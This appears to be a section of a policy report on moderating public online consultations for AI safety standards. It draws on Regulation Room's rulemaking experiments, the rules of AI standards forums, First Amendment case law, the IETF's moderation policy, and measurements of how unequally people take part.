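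The mortgage consultation provides the best hint of an effect on a final rule. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed new duties for mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and deal with borrowers in trouble. On the site, some borrowers said they had been refused easier payments and learned too late that the refusal rested on a wrong calculation of their home's net present value. The proposal didn't require anyone to show borrowers the figures behind such a refusal, but the final rule did. Farina and Newhart point out the change but don't claim that the comments caused it. Other commenters may have asked for the same thing, or CFPB's staff may have thought of it. The bureau's choices were also limited because the rule implemented parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, including a duty to correct errors that borrowers report, as CFPB's *2013 RESPA Servicing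 Final Rule* (2013) explains.

Borrowers also found a flaw in a provision they otherwise liked. CFPB wanted lenders to respond when a borrower reported an error by phone, and would have let them respond by phone as well. Several people warned that a borrower might hang up believing the matter was settled while the lender's records still showed the debt. Of all the examples from the three consultations, this one would help a drafter most, because the commenters addressed a particular provision, explained from experience how it could go wrong, and made it obvious that the remedy was to require a written response.

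Farina and Newhart describe what people said about the truck and airport rules but don't connect it with any change in the rules' text. Farina and colleagues report that 1,544 people took part across all five rules the site had hosted by then, and that 609 of them wrote 1,537 comments, about two and a half each. In some of the consultations, up to 98% of participants were new to rulemaking.

These figures are good evidence that the site brought in new people and widened the range of people heard, but they don't measure the quality of the comments. The examples are some evidence of quality, but the researchers chose them from their own site, and we don't know what share of the 1,537 comments was equally useful. CFPB's director, Richard Cordray, said in 2014 that this kind of discussion "deepens knowledge on both sides" and was worth the effort. His bureau was in a good position to judge the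 results because it had to read them, but it had also chosen to support the programme.

### Who came and who stayed away

Farina and Newhart sort potential participants into four types, which need different kinds of help and bring different knowledge:

| Type | Example from the truck-log rule | What they can offer | What happened on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated stakeholders | The trade association of large trucking companies | Data, legal argument and technical analysis | Almost none posted on any of the five rules |
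| Missing stakeholders | Drivers and owners of small trucking firms | First-hand knowledge of the problem | The team recruited them and got its best results from them |
| Unaffiliated experts | Researchers on driver fatigue | Specialist knowledge without a stake in the outcome | A few posted on other rules, although the team hadn't recruited experts |
| Interested members of the public | Ordinary motorists | Reactions to simple choices, such as the layout of a label | The team didn't recruit them for this rule |

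Companies and associations stayed away from Regulation Room, although early supporters of online consultation had hoped that they would challenge each other's evidence in public. These organizations were used to filing long documents and disliked being told that they couldn't paste in a 15-page letter, as the site limited each comment to 5,000 characters. Anyone could read the site without registering, and Farina and Newhart suspect that the organizations assigned someone to read the discussion so that they could answer other people's points in their own letters without exposing their arguments to a reply.

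Regulation Room failed to get established organisations to argue with each other in public. It added comments to the docket from people who wouldn't otherwise have written, but it didn't improve what the regular commenters wrote.

### Was it the discussion that helped?

The Cornell team did several things at once: it recruited people, explained the proposal in plain language, showed them where to put each point and asked them questions. Any of these could have improved their comments even if they had never seen each other's. A borrower who had lost a home because of a wrong calculation could have told that story in a private letter if someone had explained the rule and invited the letter. The warning about phone calls doesn't seem to depend on discussion either, though several people made it and some may have got it from others.

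There was no comparison group. Nobody randomly assigned truckers to either the forum or a private comment form with the same summary, then had independent readers grade their comments. The closest thing to a baseline is DOT's prediction that comments would be vague. People who take the trouble to register on an unfamiliar website may well write better than average in any format.

The choice of rules also favoured the site. The agencies and researchers picked proposals that affected an identifiable group of people who rarely commented but knew something useful, and avoided rules that raised highly complex scientific, technical or economic questions. This was sensible if the aim was to help agencies, but it means the results show only what a forum can do in good conditions.

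Finally, the people who designed and ran the site also evaluated it. Farina and colleagues say their paper offers lessons from experience and is not an experiment or an evaluation. In *Democratic Deliberation in the Wild*, they accept that research on live government decisions lacks the control of a normal experiment. They also report failures, such as the absence of large companies, which makes their account more credible. Still, an outside evaluator might have counted the unhelpful comments too.

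Farina and Newhart's claim that newcomers won't put in the effort unless their posts count in the decision needs similar caution, because they didn't test it by comparing a forum that counted with one that didn't. They warn agencies against "halfway measures", such as encouraging discussion on one site and then sending people to another to write a "real" comment. The UK Hub did almost exactly this when its thread on ISO/IEC 42001 sent readers to BSI's website to comment, and nobody used the thread to discuss the draft. That fits the claim, but the Hub also lacked the recruitment and the plain-language summaries, and the lack of either might explain why nobody discussed the draft there.

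A post in NIST's Slack channel isn't an official record, but the people drafting the text can read it, and that may be enough for an engineer who cares more about the wording than the formalities. Regulation Room's users also reached the agency through the team's summary rather than as individual formal commenters. People seem to need a believable promise that someone with influence over the text will consider what they wrote.

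### What controlled studies have found

Researchers have run more controlled studies of deliberation in groups they selected and briefed than of discussion in open forums. Several studies that Farina and colleagues review found that people's views on policy can shift substantially once they have balanced information and time to discuss it, but Farina and Newhart cite two studies from the 1990s in which views didn't shift substantially. These results are a good reason to inform people before asking for their views. They're weaker evidence that discussion helps, because participants usually received information and discussion together, as on Regulation Room.

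A 2007 experiment by Seong-Jae Min comes closer to the conditions of an online forum. Min compared online and face-to-face deliberation among a fairly small number of communications students. Both groups learned about the issue and became more confident that they could influence politics and more willing to take part in it, though willingness rose somewhat less online. Min also observed some heated discussion and some hardening of existing opinions. The study suggests that people can learn from an online discussion, but it did not compare discussion with separate written comments or measure whether a drafter could have used what the participants wrote.

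Another experiment, by Daniel Rodriguez and Mathew McCubbins in 2006, raises a problem for Cornell's approach. They found that decisions got worse when taking part in a deliberation had a cost. Regulation Room deliberately made users register, give a working email address and answer questions about their interest in the rule and their experience of rulemaking. Farina and colleagues defend this by arguing that people who find registration too much trouble are unlikely to engage thoughtfully with the issues. That may be true of many, but it's an assumption, and a driver with useful knowledge, ten spare minutes and only a phone would be an exception. The experiment doesn't refute the design, since costs in a laboratory differ from the effort of signing up to a website, but it does show that the people kept out by a barrier aren't always those with the least to offer.

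None of this research answers the question directly, because none of it compares the comments that the same people write with and without discussion, given the same information.

### How far the results carry over to AI drafts

The best guide here is the Cornell team's idea of "information load", the amount and difficulty of what someone must understand before they can comment usefully. When regulators wanted to add a warning sound to near-silent electric cars, people only had to listen to the options, so the load was low. The load was fairly high for travellers who wanted to comment on kiosks, because they needed to know which technical standards DOT was considering, when the standards would apply and how DOT would check compliance. Specialists in accessible web design could follow the same proposal easily. The higher the load for a particular group, the more effort it takes to get useful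 comments from that group.

An AI safety standard can contain passages of both kinds. NIST's draft guidelines, for example, include a practice on protecting employees who report safety problems. An engineer who once decided against reporting something can explain what would have made it easier without understanding the rest of the document. Organisations that buy AI systems have similar knowledge. The Hub member who complained that large vendors couldn't explain their own products was a missing stakeholder in Cornell's sense, and a moderator could have asked which questions the vendors had failed to answer. Regulation Room's results are encouraging for passages like these.

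They are of little help with a draft on measuring whether a model gives dangerous assistance to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Few people know enough to improve such a draft, even with a plain-language summary, so the drafter needs unaffiliated experts. Farina and Newhart expect that experts would write useful comments with little or no moderation, because they are trained to give reasons. But the Cornell team never set out to recruit experts, so Farina and Newhart describe the chance of attracting them as largely unknown. They speculate that short comment periods and the lack of pay would put some off. A further difficulty in AI is that many of the people who know most about the latest models work for the companies that build them.

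Those companies are the sophisticated stakeholders, and nothing in Cornell's results suggests their policy staff would argue in a public thread if they could send a letter instead. AI engineers might behave differently from trucking associations, because many already discuss technical work on public sites such as GitHub. But an engineer who posts an opinion there doesn't commit their employer to a position on a safety standard. If a drafter mainly wants organisations to respond to each other, a second comment period for replies would be cheaper than a forum and closer to what organisations already do.

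Standards committees may also find newcomers' knowledge awkward to use. Regulation Room's users often made their points by telling stories about their own experiences. Farina, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Regulation Room*, conclude that novices approach policy questions differently from insiders, and that officials must be willing to accept unfamiliar forms of knowledge and pay for the support that newcomers need. One person's story can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. That is still new information to a drafter who hadn't thought of the failure, and the committee can look for data on its frequency afterwards.

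A standards body can open only part of a draft to discussion. Cornell's researchers advise agencies to use a forum only for issues where the people they hope to attract have something to add, and to keep the ordinary comment process open for everything else. For the misuse guidelines, NIST could have put the practices on reporting problems and protecting staff into a moderated forum, with plain summaries and an effort to recruit people who had worked on AI products. It could have taken advice on biological and chemical testing from specialists.

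## How are these forums moderated, and what may moderators remove?

Moderation is everything a forum's host does to manage the discussion, from sorting and answering posts to removing posts and users. Moderators on Cornell's Regulation Room almost never removed anything and spent most of their time on facilitation, which means helping participants give reasons, facts and relevant detail. AI bodies have published rules for their own online spaces, but these deal mostly with manners, relevance and confidential data, and are little help to a moderator handling a contested technical draft. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also limits what a US public body may hide.

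The best account of moderators' daily work and the most detailed rules on disruptive participants both come from outside AI safety. The account comes from a consultation on debt collection, and the rules come from a body that writes internet standards.

### One comment's path through moderation

From November 2013 to February 2014, people could use Regulation Room to discuss the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's proposal for new rules on debt collectors. For *The Magic Sauce*, Epstein and Leshed (2016) interviewed eight students who had moderated the discussion. The students showed on a screen what they would do with a comment and explained why.

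The discussion ran for 115 days and drew 8,480 visitors, of whom 377 registered and 224 (about 2.6% of visitors) commented. They wrote 956 comments, and moderators posted 250 replies, about one for every four comments. Seventeen graduate students moderated at first, all but one from the law school. Two staff members covered for them during the winter break, and eight of the students continued afterward.

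Suppose a borrower who is new to the site writes that debt collectors should have to stop phoning people at work, and gives no reason. The comment joins a list on the moderators' private screen, which shows whether each comment is unread, in progress or done. One moderator is responsible for everything that arrives during a shift of 4 to 12 hours. One student moderator said he never had more than two to eight comments in a shift, and he took them in order. But the consultation attracted a lot of attention when it opened, and another student remembered 200 comments a day, so moderators had to decide which to deal with first.

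Moderators first checked quickly for incivility, because one personal attack can deter other people from taking part. In seven consultations over five years, only a couple of the thousands of comments contained offensive language or personal attacks. Moderators could black out part of a comment or hide all of it, but they rarely needed to, so they spent most of their effort on whether comments were relevant and supported by reasons.

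The borrower's comment would come near the top of the list, because the protocol required moderators to answer all first-time commenters. The moderator would open the comment in its thread to see what the borrower was responding to, and check the borrower's profile for earlier comments. If the comment was under the wrong section of the proposal, the moderator would point to the right one. The moderator would probably ask this borrower why they wanted the change, or what had happened when a collector called.

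An instructor then reviewed the student's draft reply, and they exchanged drafts by email until the instructor approved it. Students needed this approval for every reply until they had shown that they could moderate well. After that, they consulted instructors only about difficult comments. All replies appeared under the shared name "moderator", and the site emailed each one to the commenter with a link back to the discussion.

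The moderators hoped that a quick reply would bring the borrower back. Epstein and Leshed write that earlier consultations had shown this effect, but later in the paper they call it an assumption, and they give no return rates. A borrower who came back with a reason usually heard nothing more, because the moderator had what the agency needed. People who regularly wrote thoughtful comments also got few replies, although a moderator could mark a comment as a recommended example for others.

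The moderators used the term "serial commenters" for people who kept posting the same points, either with little support or at great length and from one side only. They first asked these people for reasons or personal experience, as they would ask anyone else, and stopped answering if the comments didn't change. One student explained that two replies to newcomers were more likely to produce something useful than trying again to persuade someone who had ignored such requests for two months.

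That is a sensible way to save moderators' scarce time, but it doesn't help anyone else. Serial commenters could keep posting, and other readers still had to scroll past them. The policy could also go wrong if someone was repeating a good objection because nobody had dealt with it. A moderator would need to check for that before giving up, which may take some expertise in a technical discussion.

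The order in which moderators worked could also disadvantage inexperienced commenters. One student admitted that at first he tried to avoid long personal stories, because he had to work out which part of the rule they were about, if any. Another put off comments with odd capital letters and misspelled words. The site existed to hear from people without experience of rulemaking, who often make their points through stories, so on the busiest days the people it had recruited could wait longest for help. Moderators were supposed to give every comment full attention regardless of its style, but under pressure they developed these shortcuts, which their instructors had not taught them.

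### How much of this work can a host afford?

*Facilitative Moderation for Online Participation in eRulemaking* (Park, Cardie and colleagues, 2012) includes figures from four earlier consultations. They suggest that a smaller share of comments gets a reply when a discussion is busy. The last row comes from Epstein and Leshed, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Consultation | Commenters | Comments | Moderator replies | Replies per 100 comments |
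|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting by commercial drivers | 18 | 32 | 16 | 50 |
| Accessible air travel | 31 | 103 | 60 | 58 |
| Electronic truck logs | 68 | 235 | 104 | 44 |
| Airline passengers' rights | 348 | 931 | 197 | 21 |
| Debt collection | 224 | 956 | 250 | 26 |

(Farina and Newhart's count of 72 contributors to the truck-log discussion is slightly higher than the one here.)

Moderators wrote about one reply for every two comments in the three small consultations, and about one for every four or five in the two large ones. Lack of time may be one reason, since the pattern fits what the students said about their busiest days. Large discussions probably also contain more comments that repeat earlier ones or need no answer. Epstein and Leshed estimate that the Cornell team could handle one or two consultations at a time, while federal agencies produce around 4,000 rules a year.

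A standards body that publishes a few drafts a year has a much smaller task. At the UK's AI Standards Hub, where a typical thread has one participant, one staff member could answer every post. Moderation would become expensive only if the forum became popular, or if a controversial draft drew a few hundred comments within days, as the debt-collection proposal did. The host would then need extra trained moderators at short notice. Cornell's student moderators cost little because they were taking a course, but they left after a semester or two and had to learn much of the job while doing it.

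It is harder to say whether the replies were worth the effort. Epstein and Leshed report that policymakers' feedback was favourable, but they had worked with the Cornell project for three years, relied on moderators' own accounts, and didn't compare comments before and after a moderator's question. A useful measure would be the share of people who gave a reason after a moderator asked for one.

Park and colleagues have firmer evidence that comments from the site mattered than there is for the mortgage rule, where nobody traced the new wording to the site. In its final rule on airline passengers' rights, the Department of Transportation discussed Regulation Room comments in almost 20 sections and acknowledged that they had influenced its decision to require clearer fare advertising, which airlines had opposed. Park and colleagues add that several of the comments the department mentioned came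 about because moderators had referred users to others with similar ideas. They were describing their own project, and they don't show what those users would have written otherwise, but this is at least an example of moderators connecting users, which a form for separate comments can't do.

### How far should moderators step in?

Park and colleagues' protocol lists nineteen things a moderator may do. Only two of them, hiding inappropriate content and keeping the discussion civil, are policing. Six are ways to improve a comment, such as correcting a misunderstanding of the proposal, asking for data, or asking the commenter to think of an alternative. Others include thanking people, fixing technical problems, explaining that a request is beyond the agency's powers, and putting a question to everyone in the discussion.

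Epstein and Leshed describe a dilemma over how much moderators should intervene, drawing on studies of face-to-face groups. Vocal interest groups can take over when facilitators are passive, according to Dillard, but Spada and Vreeland warn that involved facilitators may bias what people say. Levine and colleagues raise a third worry, that participants lose some of their independence.

The White House's 2009 online consultation on open government, which had no active facilitation, is an example of the first danger. Users voted irrelevant ideas to the top. When they were meant to draft text together, they often replaced other people's wording entirely with their own, then got friends to vote for their version. Voting made this worse, so passive moderation wasn't the only cause, but a moderator could have asked users what was wrong with the wording they had deleted.

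Moderators can bias a discussion without removing anything. If the Harvard network and the software association had debated risk thresholds for NIST's misuse guidelines in a thread, a moderator might have asked the association for evidence that nobody can measure misuse risk but, perhaps without noticing the difference, not questioned the network's claim that developers will underrate their own risks. Anyone reading the thread later would see the association struggling to support its case and the network apparently not needing to.

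The danger is greater when the drafting body moderates its own forum, because its staff may find criticism of their text less convincing than praise. Cornell's moderators worked outside the agencies, learned to ask neutral, open-ended questions, and had supervisors who could catch any that were leading. These are reasonable precautions, but nobody measured whether the moderators treated supporters and opponents alike. The moderators also all posted as "moderator," so participants could not tell whether the same person kept challenging them.

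In research covered by Epstein and Leshed's review, moderators who only policed messages made participants more suspicious of the process and excluded people from groups that already took part less. More facilitative moderation brought in more of those people. Doing less therefore isn't obviously safer, and on balance the evidence favours asking questions over leaving people alone, provided that the moderator asks all sides for the same kind of support. Decisions to hide a comment, recommend one, or stop answering somebody deserve the closest check, because the moderator is then judging the contribution instead of trying to improve it.

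### What AI bodies' rules cover

The AI bodies' published rules mostly cover conduct and give little guidance on facilitation. AI Standards Hub's *Community rules* requires users of the UK Hub to be civil, stay on topic, act legally, and respect other users' privacy. The Hub may warn users who break these rules or remove their accounts. NIST's code of conduct for the Slack channel where people discuss its security overlays is mostly about data. Australia's National AI Centre, a government body that promotes the responsible use of AI, has published *Social media community guidelines* for comments on its social media pages. They were not written for people working on a standard, but they are the most detailed of the three sets of rules on what the host may remove.

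Four problems seem likely in a forum on AI safety standards. One person may dominate a thread, a poster may hide that their employer has an interest in the standard's wording, someone may publish technical detail that helps criminals, and a moderator may remove a post by mistake.

| Problem | UK Hub's four rules | NIST's code for Slack | National AI Centre's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person dominates | No rule | No limit on posts, only on stored files (20 gigabytes) | No rule on volume; repeat offenders may lose access |
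| Undisclosed employer | No duty to disclose; no advertising | No duty to disclose | No duty to disclose; no impersonation or commercial promotion |
| Safety-sensitive detail | No specific rule; no encouraging illegal activity | No sensitive data | No specific rule; posts must be lawful |
| Mistaken removal | No appeal in the four rules | No appeal in the code | The Centre will review a decision on request |

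None of the three would help a moderator deal with a serial commenter who is polite, relevant and lawful. The Hub and the Centre could act if the comments strayed from the topic, but a person can dominate a thread with comments that are all on topic.

The Hub's privacy rule bars members from disclosing information that another member hasn't chosen to share on the site, so it could protect someone who is hiding their employer. If a buyer of AI systems recognised that the person arguing against a testing requirement worked for a large vendor, the buyer would break the rule by saying so in the thread. There are good reasons for such a rule, since people may face harassment or trouble at work. The Hub could keep it and still ask members to state any financial interest in a draft when they comment on it.

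NIST's code comes closest to dealing with dangerous technical detail. It forbids users to share proprietary, financial or personal information, or anything else their "OU" (apparently their organisational unit) defines as sensitive. An outside engineer has no unit at NIST, and may not know whether the ban covers an unpatched way round a model's safeguards, for example. Such a post could be the best evidence that a draft control doesn't work, but it could also help an attacker, so the engineer needs to know where to send it privately. Users who are unsure are supposed to ask their team owner or, if they work at NIST, an IT security officer, but the code was evidently written for employees.

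The code has no rule on civility or relevance. NIST's administrators can remove people who break the code, but someone who posted insults or flooded the channel with off-topic arguments wouldn't clearly be breaking it.

The National AI Centre goes much further, banning party politics, unproven accusations, false information about AI, and links to any website outside the Australian government. Those limits may suit a government Facebook page, where staff moderate comments on posts about events and training. In a standards forum, the ban on links would stop contributors from citing research papers, and the ban on false information would require moderators to settle questions that experts still dispute. A standards body that copied all these rules would lose much of the evidence it opened the forum to collect.

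The Centre is alone in offering a review, although its own staff would carry it out. The Hub closed the thread containing its rules to replies, so members can't question the rules there either. (It also has longer terms of use, to which the rules link.)

### What may a US public body hide or delete?

A federal agency that opens a forum can restrict it to certain subjects, but other people must be able to understand and apply the restriction. The leading recent example is *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Tabak* (Garcia, 2024), which the federal appeals court in Washington decided on 30 July 2024. The case involved the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency.

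NIH let the public comment on its Facebook and Instagram posts but prohibited "off-topic" comments. It lacked the staff to read them all, so it used a filter that hid any comment containing certain words, including "animal", "monkey", "testing", "torture", "cruel" and, for a time, the name of the animal rights organisation PETA. The filter hid a campaigner's comment that it was time for an open conversation about the animal testing NIH funds. The platforms typically don't tell people when their comments have been hidden.

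The court first had to decide what kind of forum the comment threads were, because the constitutional test depends on it. In a park, on a pavement, or in a space the government has deliberately opened to general debate, a restriction on content must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in constitutional law. In a "limited public forum", which the government has opened only for certain groups or subjects, restrictions must be reasonable given the forum's purpose and must not favour one viewpoint.

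PETA argued that NIH had in practice opened its threads to everything, since many comments that broke its guidelines had stayed up. The judges disagreed, holding that the threads were limited public forums because NIH had announced limits in advance and made a real attempt to enforce them, even though the enforcement was patchy. Under this reasoning, a standards body's moderators can keep a thread to one part of a draft, and they don't lose that power each time they miss a comment that breaks the rules.

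But NIH's restriction was still unreasonable, for several reasons:

- Many of NIH's own posts were about research on animals. One showed the eye of an anaesthetised zebrafish, and NIH's lawyers admitted that a comment on animal testing would have been on topic there.
- NIH had never defined "off-topic", either for the public or for its moderators, who relied on experience.
- The filter ignored context. It worked in the same way on every post, and one listed word was enough to hide a long and relevant comment.
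- NIH didn't check for mistakes by hand, and users had little or no way to get a comment restored.
- The chosen words mostly caught critics of animal testing.

Garcia did not decide whether the word lists amounted to viewpoint discrimination, because the rule was unreasonable and that was enough to settle the case. PETA hadn't challenged NIH's other prohibitions, such as those on profanity and repetitive posts, so the court did not rule on them.

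The trial judge had taken a different view, according to MediaPost's *Animal Rights Activists Lose Fight With NIH Over Social Media Comments*. She thought that enforcing a comment policy online was such an endless task that courts couldn't demand the consistency possible on a smaller scale. If they did, she feared, agencies would restrict access to their pages much more severely. Her worry is fair, since a cautious agency might respond to the final ruling by turning comments off. But the appeals court asked for a definition rather than perfect consistency, and gave weight to the lack of any way to correct errors. A small standards forum could easily provide both a definition and a way to correct errors.

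NIST could define a comment as on topic if it refers to a passage in the draft or proposes something to add. A general argument that nobody should build advanced AI would then be off topic, and a moderator could move it to an open thread instead of deleting it. The same comment would be on topic if the draft asked when developers should stop training a model, so a word filter couldn't distinguish the two cases.

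The ruling is also relevant to serial commenters. NIH complained in court about an "alarming number" of repetitive comments on animal testing, but it couldn't say how many would have been acceptable. A fixed daily limit on each person's posts in a thread would at least avoid that problem, and it would apply equally to people on every side.

NIST's Slack channel may count as a designated public forum, where restrictions on content face the stricter test, because its code has no rule on subject matter. Garcia cites earlier cases in which courts treated government pages that were open to comment without restrictions as forums of this kind. A court might infer a limit on subject matter from NIST's description of the channel as a place to discuss the overlays, since judges also look at a forum's stated purpose, but a sentence on relevance in the code would make the limit clearer. This argument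 is an inference from the NIH case, and courts could treat a chat channel that people apply to join differently from a Facebook page.

In another 2024 decision, *Lindke v. Freed*, the Supreme Court considered a city manager in Michigan, James Freed, who had deleted a critic's comments from his Facebook page and blocked the critic. The justices held that an official's social media activity counts as government action only if the official had actual authority to speak for the government and was purporting to use it. A channel that NIST runs in its own name clearly meets this test. But a NIST scientist who discussed a draft on a personal page could normally delete replies, unless the scientist had authority to speak for NIST and claimed to be using it in the posts.

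The First Amendment restricts government, so a private US host such as the AI Alliance has more freedom to remove posts than a government host. The amendment does not apply to the UK Hub or Australia's National AI Centre.

### How internet engineers deal with disruptive participants

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has held open discussions for much longer than any AI body. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and its working groups settle questions by "rough consensus" instead of a vote. This gives a persistent objector considerable power to delay decisions.

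Under the IETF's 2004 rules, the chair of a working group could temporarily suspend someone from the group's mailing list. For wider disruption, the IETF's steering group could propose to revoke a person's posting rights after consulting the whole community. *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026) lists several problems with these rules. People never agreed on a definition of disruption, so chairs applied different criteria. The suspension procedure was slow and was designed for offenders who could be reasoned with. Chairs could act only on their own list, even when someone was disrupting several. The steering group rarely revoked posting rights, and when it did, people thought it heavy-handed. There was no procedure for chat groups or GitHub, although much of the work had moved there.

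The steering group has approved replacement rules, according to the IESG's *Protocol Action*. The old rules apply until a new team of moderators has written detailed procedures and the steering group has approved them.

Under the new policy, the person who runs a forum, usually the working group's chair, deals with disruption first. The team, with at least five moderators to begin with, steps in if the chair doesn't respond in time or if someone is disrupting several forums at once. The possible measures include:

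1. a private or public reprimand;
2. an automatic limit on how often someone may post;
3. checking a person's messages before they appear;
4. a temporary or indefinite suspension from one or more forums.

The moderators can restrict people, but they may not delete or edit what someone has already written. They can deal with bulk spam separately, and the company that administers the IETF can take emergency action on legal advice. Keeping posts intact suits a standards body well, because later readers can still see which objections people raised and how others answered them. It would be less suitable for a post containing dangerous technical detail, which does harm as long as it stays up.

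Moderators must immediately notify anyone they restrict. They must also tell the forum about any suspension longer than 14 days, and a person with a shorter suspension can ask them to announce it. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the area director, a senior member responsible for that field of work, then to the steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the IETF's technical direction. To keep these appeals independent, members of the steering group and the board can't serve as moderators. Someone under indefinite suspension may ask to return after a year, and once a year after that, but can't appeal a refusal. Eggert and Lear explain that endless appeals could become a way of attacking the organisation.

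The IETF does not completely define disruption but gives examples, including off-topic discussion, rudeness, repeatedly arguing against a working group's approved charter, and "sealioning", which means incessantly requesting evidence while remaining superficially polite. Disagreeing with the majority does not count as disruption by itself.

Two of these examples describe the serial commenter much better than anything in the AI bodies' rules, but moderators need to apply them carefully. A facilitator's main job is to ask people for evidence, so moderators can't treat such requests as a fault. The requests become disruptive when the person keeps asking without taking account of the answers. The rule on charters is also risky, because an AI working group's charter might leave out harm to people outside the company that builds a system, and a participant who kept pointing this out could be both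 a nuisance and right. That participant should have somewhere else to send the objection. The IETF has area directors and a steering group for such complaints.

The IETF deliberately gives its moderators wide discretion, and relies on notice, reporting and appeals to control abuse. A US agency couldn't safely allow that much discretion, since the judges in the NIH case wanted "objective, workable standards" for what moderators remove. But notice, reporting and appeals would strengthen its legal position. Garcia contrasted NIH's filter with public library filters, which the Supreme Court had upheld partly because readers could ask a librarian to unblock a page.

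The IETF's policy is too new for any results to be available. The IETF needs it because its lists are large and busy and their participants have years of shared history. A forum with twenty posts doesn't need five moderators and three levels of appeal, but it could still name the person who makes moderation decisions, tell people when it removes something and why, and let someone outside the moderation team hear complaints.

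### What software can take over

The NIH filter was a very crude form of automated moderation, and it failed mainly because it did not account for context. In 2012, Park and colleagues at Cornell tried something more ambitious. They labelled what moderators had done in two Regulation Room consultations, then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort text from examples, to spot places where a human moderator should step in. The classifiers did only slightly better than a simple baseline method, though the difference was statistically significant. They had little training data and used very basic features of the text. Today's language models are far more capable, so the result shows that the task was hard for the software of the time, but it can't be used to estimate a current model's error rate.

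Epstein and Leshed suggest automating the work that participants don't see, such as finding rude, misplaced, duplicate or unsupported comments, but leaving people to welcome newcomers. Their moderators had been warned against sounding robotic, and found it difficult to keep requests for more detail fresh after writing dozens of them. A language model could easily vary the wording, but commenters might be less willing to answer if they learned that no person had read their comments.

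A forum can tolerate more errors from filtering software if a moderator checks the flagged comments before they are hidden. Suppose two of 3,000 comments are abusive, roughly the proportion on Regulation Room. A filter that caught both and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 32 comments, 30 of them civil. A moderator could check these in a few minutes. If the software hid them automatically, about 30 people would have civil comments hidden and might never find out.

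Unsupported comments are much more common, and misjudging one does less harm. If the software wrongly decides that a comment lacks a reason, the commenter at worst gets an unnecessary question. It is therefore safer to start by automating facilitation than by automating removal, at least while a person approves each question, as Cornell's instructors did with the students' drafts.

A model may also be biased, and its bias would affect every thread in the same direction, whereas a biased student affects only the comments that arrive during one shift, and a colleague on the next shift may lean the other way. Before using a model, a standards body could test it on matched pairs of comments that make equally well-supported points for and against a draft requirement, and count how often it challenges each side. The standards body should also use posts from its own forum to measure how many acceptable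 comments the model flags and how many bad ones it misses, because a model that does well on insults may do badly on a dispute about how to test a neural network.

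## How can a few very active participants come to dominate?

Even a civil, relevant and carefully moderated discussion can consist mostly of a handful of people's opinions. On most large websites, a small share of users writes a large share of the posts, which researchers call participation inequality. This can mislead a standards body if its staff judge how many people agree with a point by counting the posts that make it.

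Nobody seems to have published figures on this for AI standards forums or standards mailing lists. The available measurements come from a project on public deliberation, social media and news sites. Some evidence on how active members gain influence comes from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Both openly give established members more say, but neither exists to revise a standard.

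### Counting posts and counting people

The simplest measure of participation inequality is the share of posts that the most active 1% or 5% of participants wrote, but it doesn't show how the other posts are spread. The Gini coefficient, which economists use mainly for incomes, takes every participant into account. It is based on the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all posts that the least active 10% of participants wrote, then the least active 20%, and so on. If everyone posted equally often, the curve would be a straight diagonal line. The more unequal the forum, the further the curve sags below that diagonal. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. It is 0 if everyone posts equally often, and close to 1 if one person in a large group writes everything.

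Suppose 100 people discuss a draft and write 300 posts:

| Participants | Posts each | Total posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 27% |
| 15 | 4 | 60 | 20% |
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 53% |

The most active 5% of participants wrote more than half of the posts. The area under the Lorenz curve is about 0.198, compared with 0.5 under the diagonal, so the Gini coefficient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.198), or about 0.60.

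Now suppose those five people oppose a clause in all their posts, and the other 95 support it in all of theirs. A drafter who counts posts finds 53% against the clause and may delete it as unpopular, while one who counts people finds only 5% against and keeps it. Counting people is the better guide to opinion in the forum, but it doesn't reliably measure public opinion, because all 100 chose to take part. It also doesn't show who is right. If one of the five has noticed that nobody can apply the clause to open models, the drafter should change it however many people like it.

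The Gini coefficient has limits too. *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy in the Decision Making* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure the overall amount of participation, so a forum where ten people post once each and one where a thousand people post fifty times each both score 0. The coefficient also depends heavily on whether silent members are counted. If another 900 people had registered in the example and never posted, it would rise from 0.60 to 0.96.

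### How unequal are real discussions?

*Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face* (2015) provides the evidence closest to a policy forum. It analyzes a project that tried several methods of public deliberation, one of which included an optional online forum. When the analysis included people who never posted, participation was far more unequal in the forum than in any of the other methods, as measured by the Gini coefficient, probably because an optional forum attracts only some of the people who could use it.

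The project also surveyed participants about how equal the discussions felt, and their answers didn't always match the counts. In all but one of the methods, white participants rated the discussion as less equal than black participants did, although being black predicted speaking or writing less in most groups. A host that wants to know whether a few people are dominating should therefore count posts as well as survey participants.

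*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) gives more detailed figures for X's Community Notes, where volunteers write notes that add context to other people's posts. The Gini coefficient for note writers was 0.679. The most active 1% wrote 28.2% of the notes, and the most active 10% wrote 58.4%. The invented forum above has a slightly lower coefficient, 0.60, so its numbers are plausible.

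A forum that becomes popular may also become more unequal. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found higher Gini coefficients in larger discussion groups on Reddit, a site with thousands of them, though the increase slowed among the very largest. The study compares groups of different sizes, so it doesn't prove that any one group becomes more unequal as it grows. Inequality also doesn't seem to go away with time, since *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms* (2026) found that it stays fairly stable within a platform.

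*Disproportionate Voices* (2025) found that most of the inequality in comments on news articles comes from very active users posting far more than their share, rather than from occasional users posting less. There was a sharp gap even between the top 1% and other active commenters. This suggests that limiting the most active users would even out a discussion more than getting everyone else to comment a second time. In the example, a limit of ten posts per person would cut the five opponents' share of posts from 53% to 26%. They would still have five times as many posts as their number would suggest, and they might have to leave out something useful.

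### Early posts and early votes

People can also gain influence by posting first. The first post in a thread often sets its subject, because later participants reply to it instead of starting a new one. There is little direct evidence of this in policy forums, though something similar happened on Regulation Room, where comments collected under the first section of a proposal.

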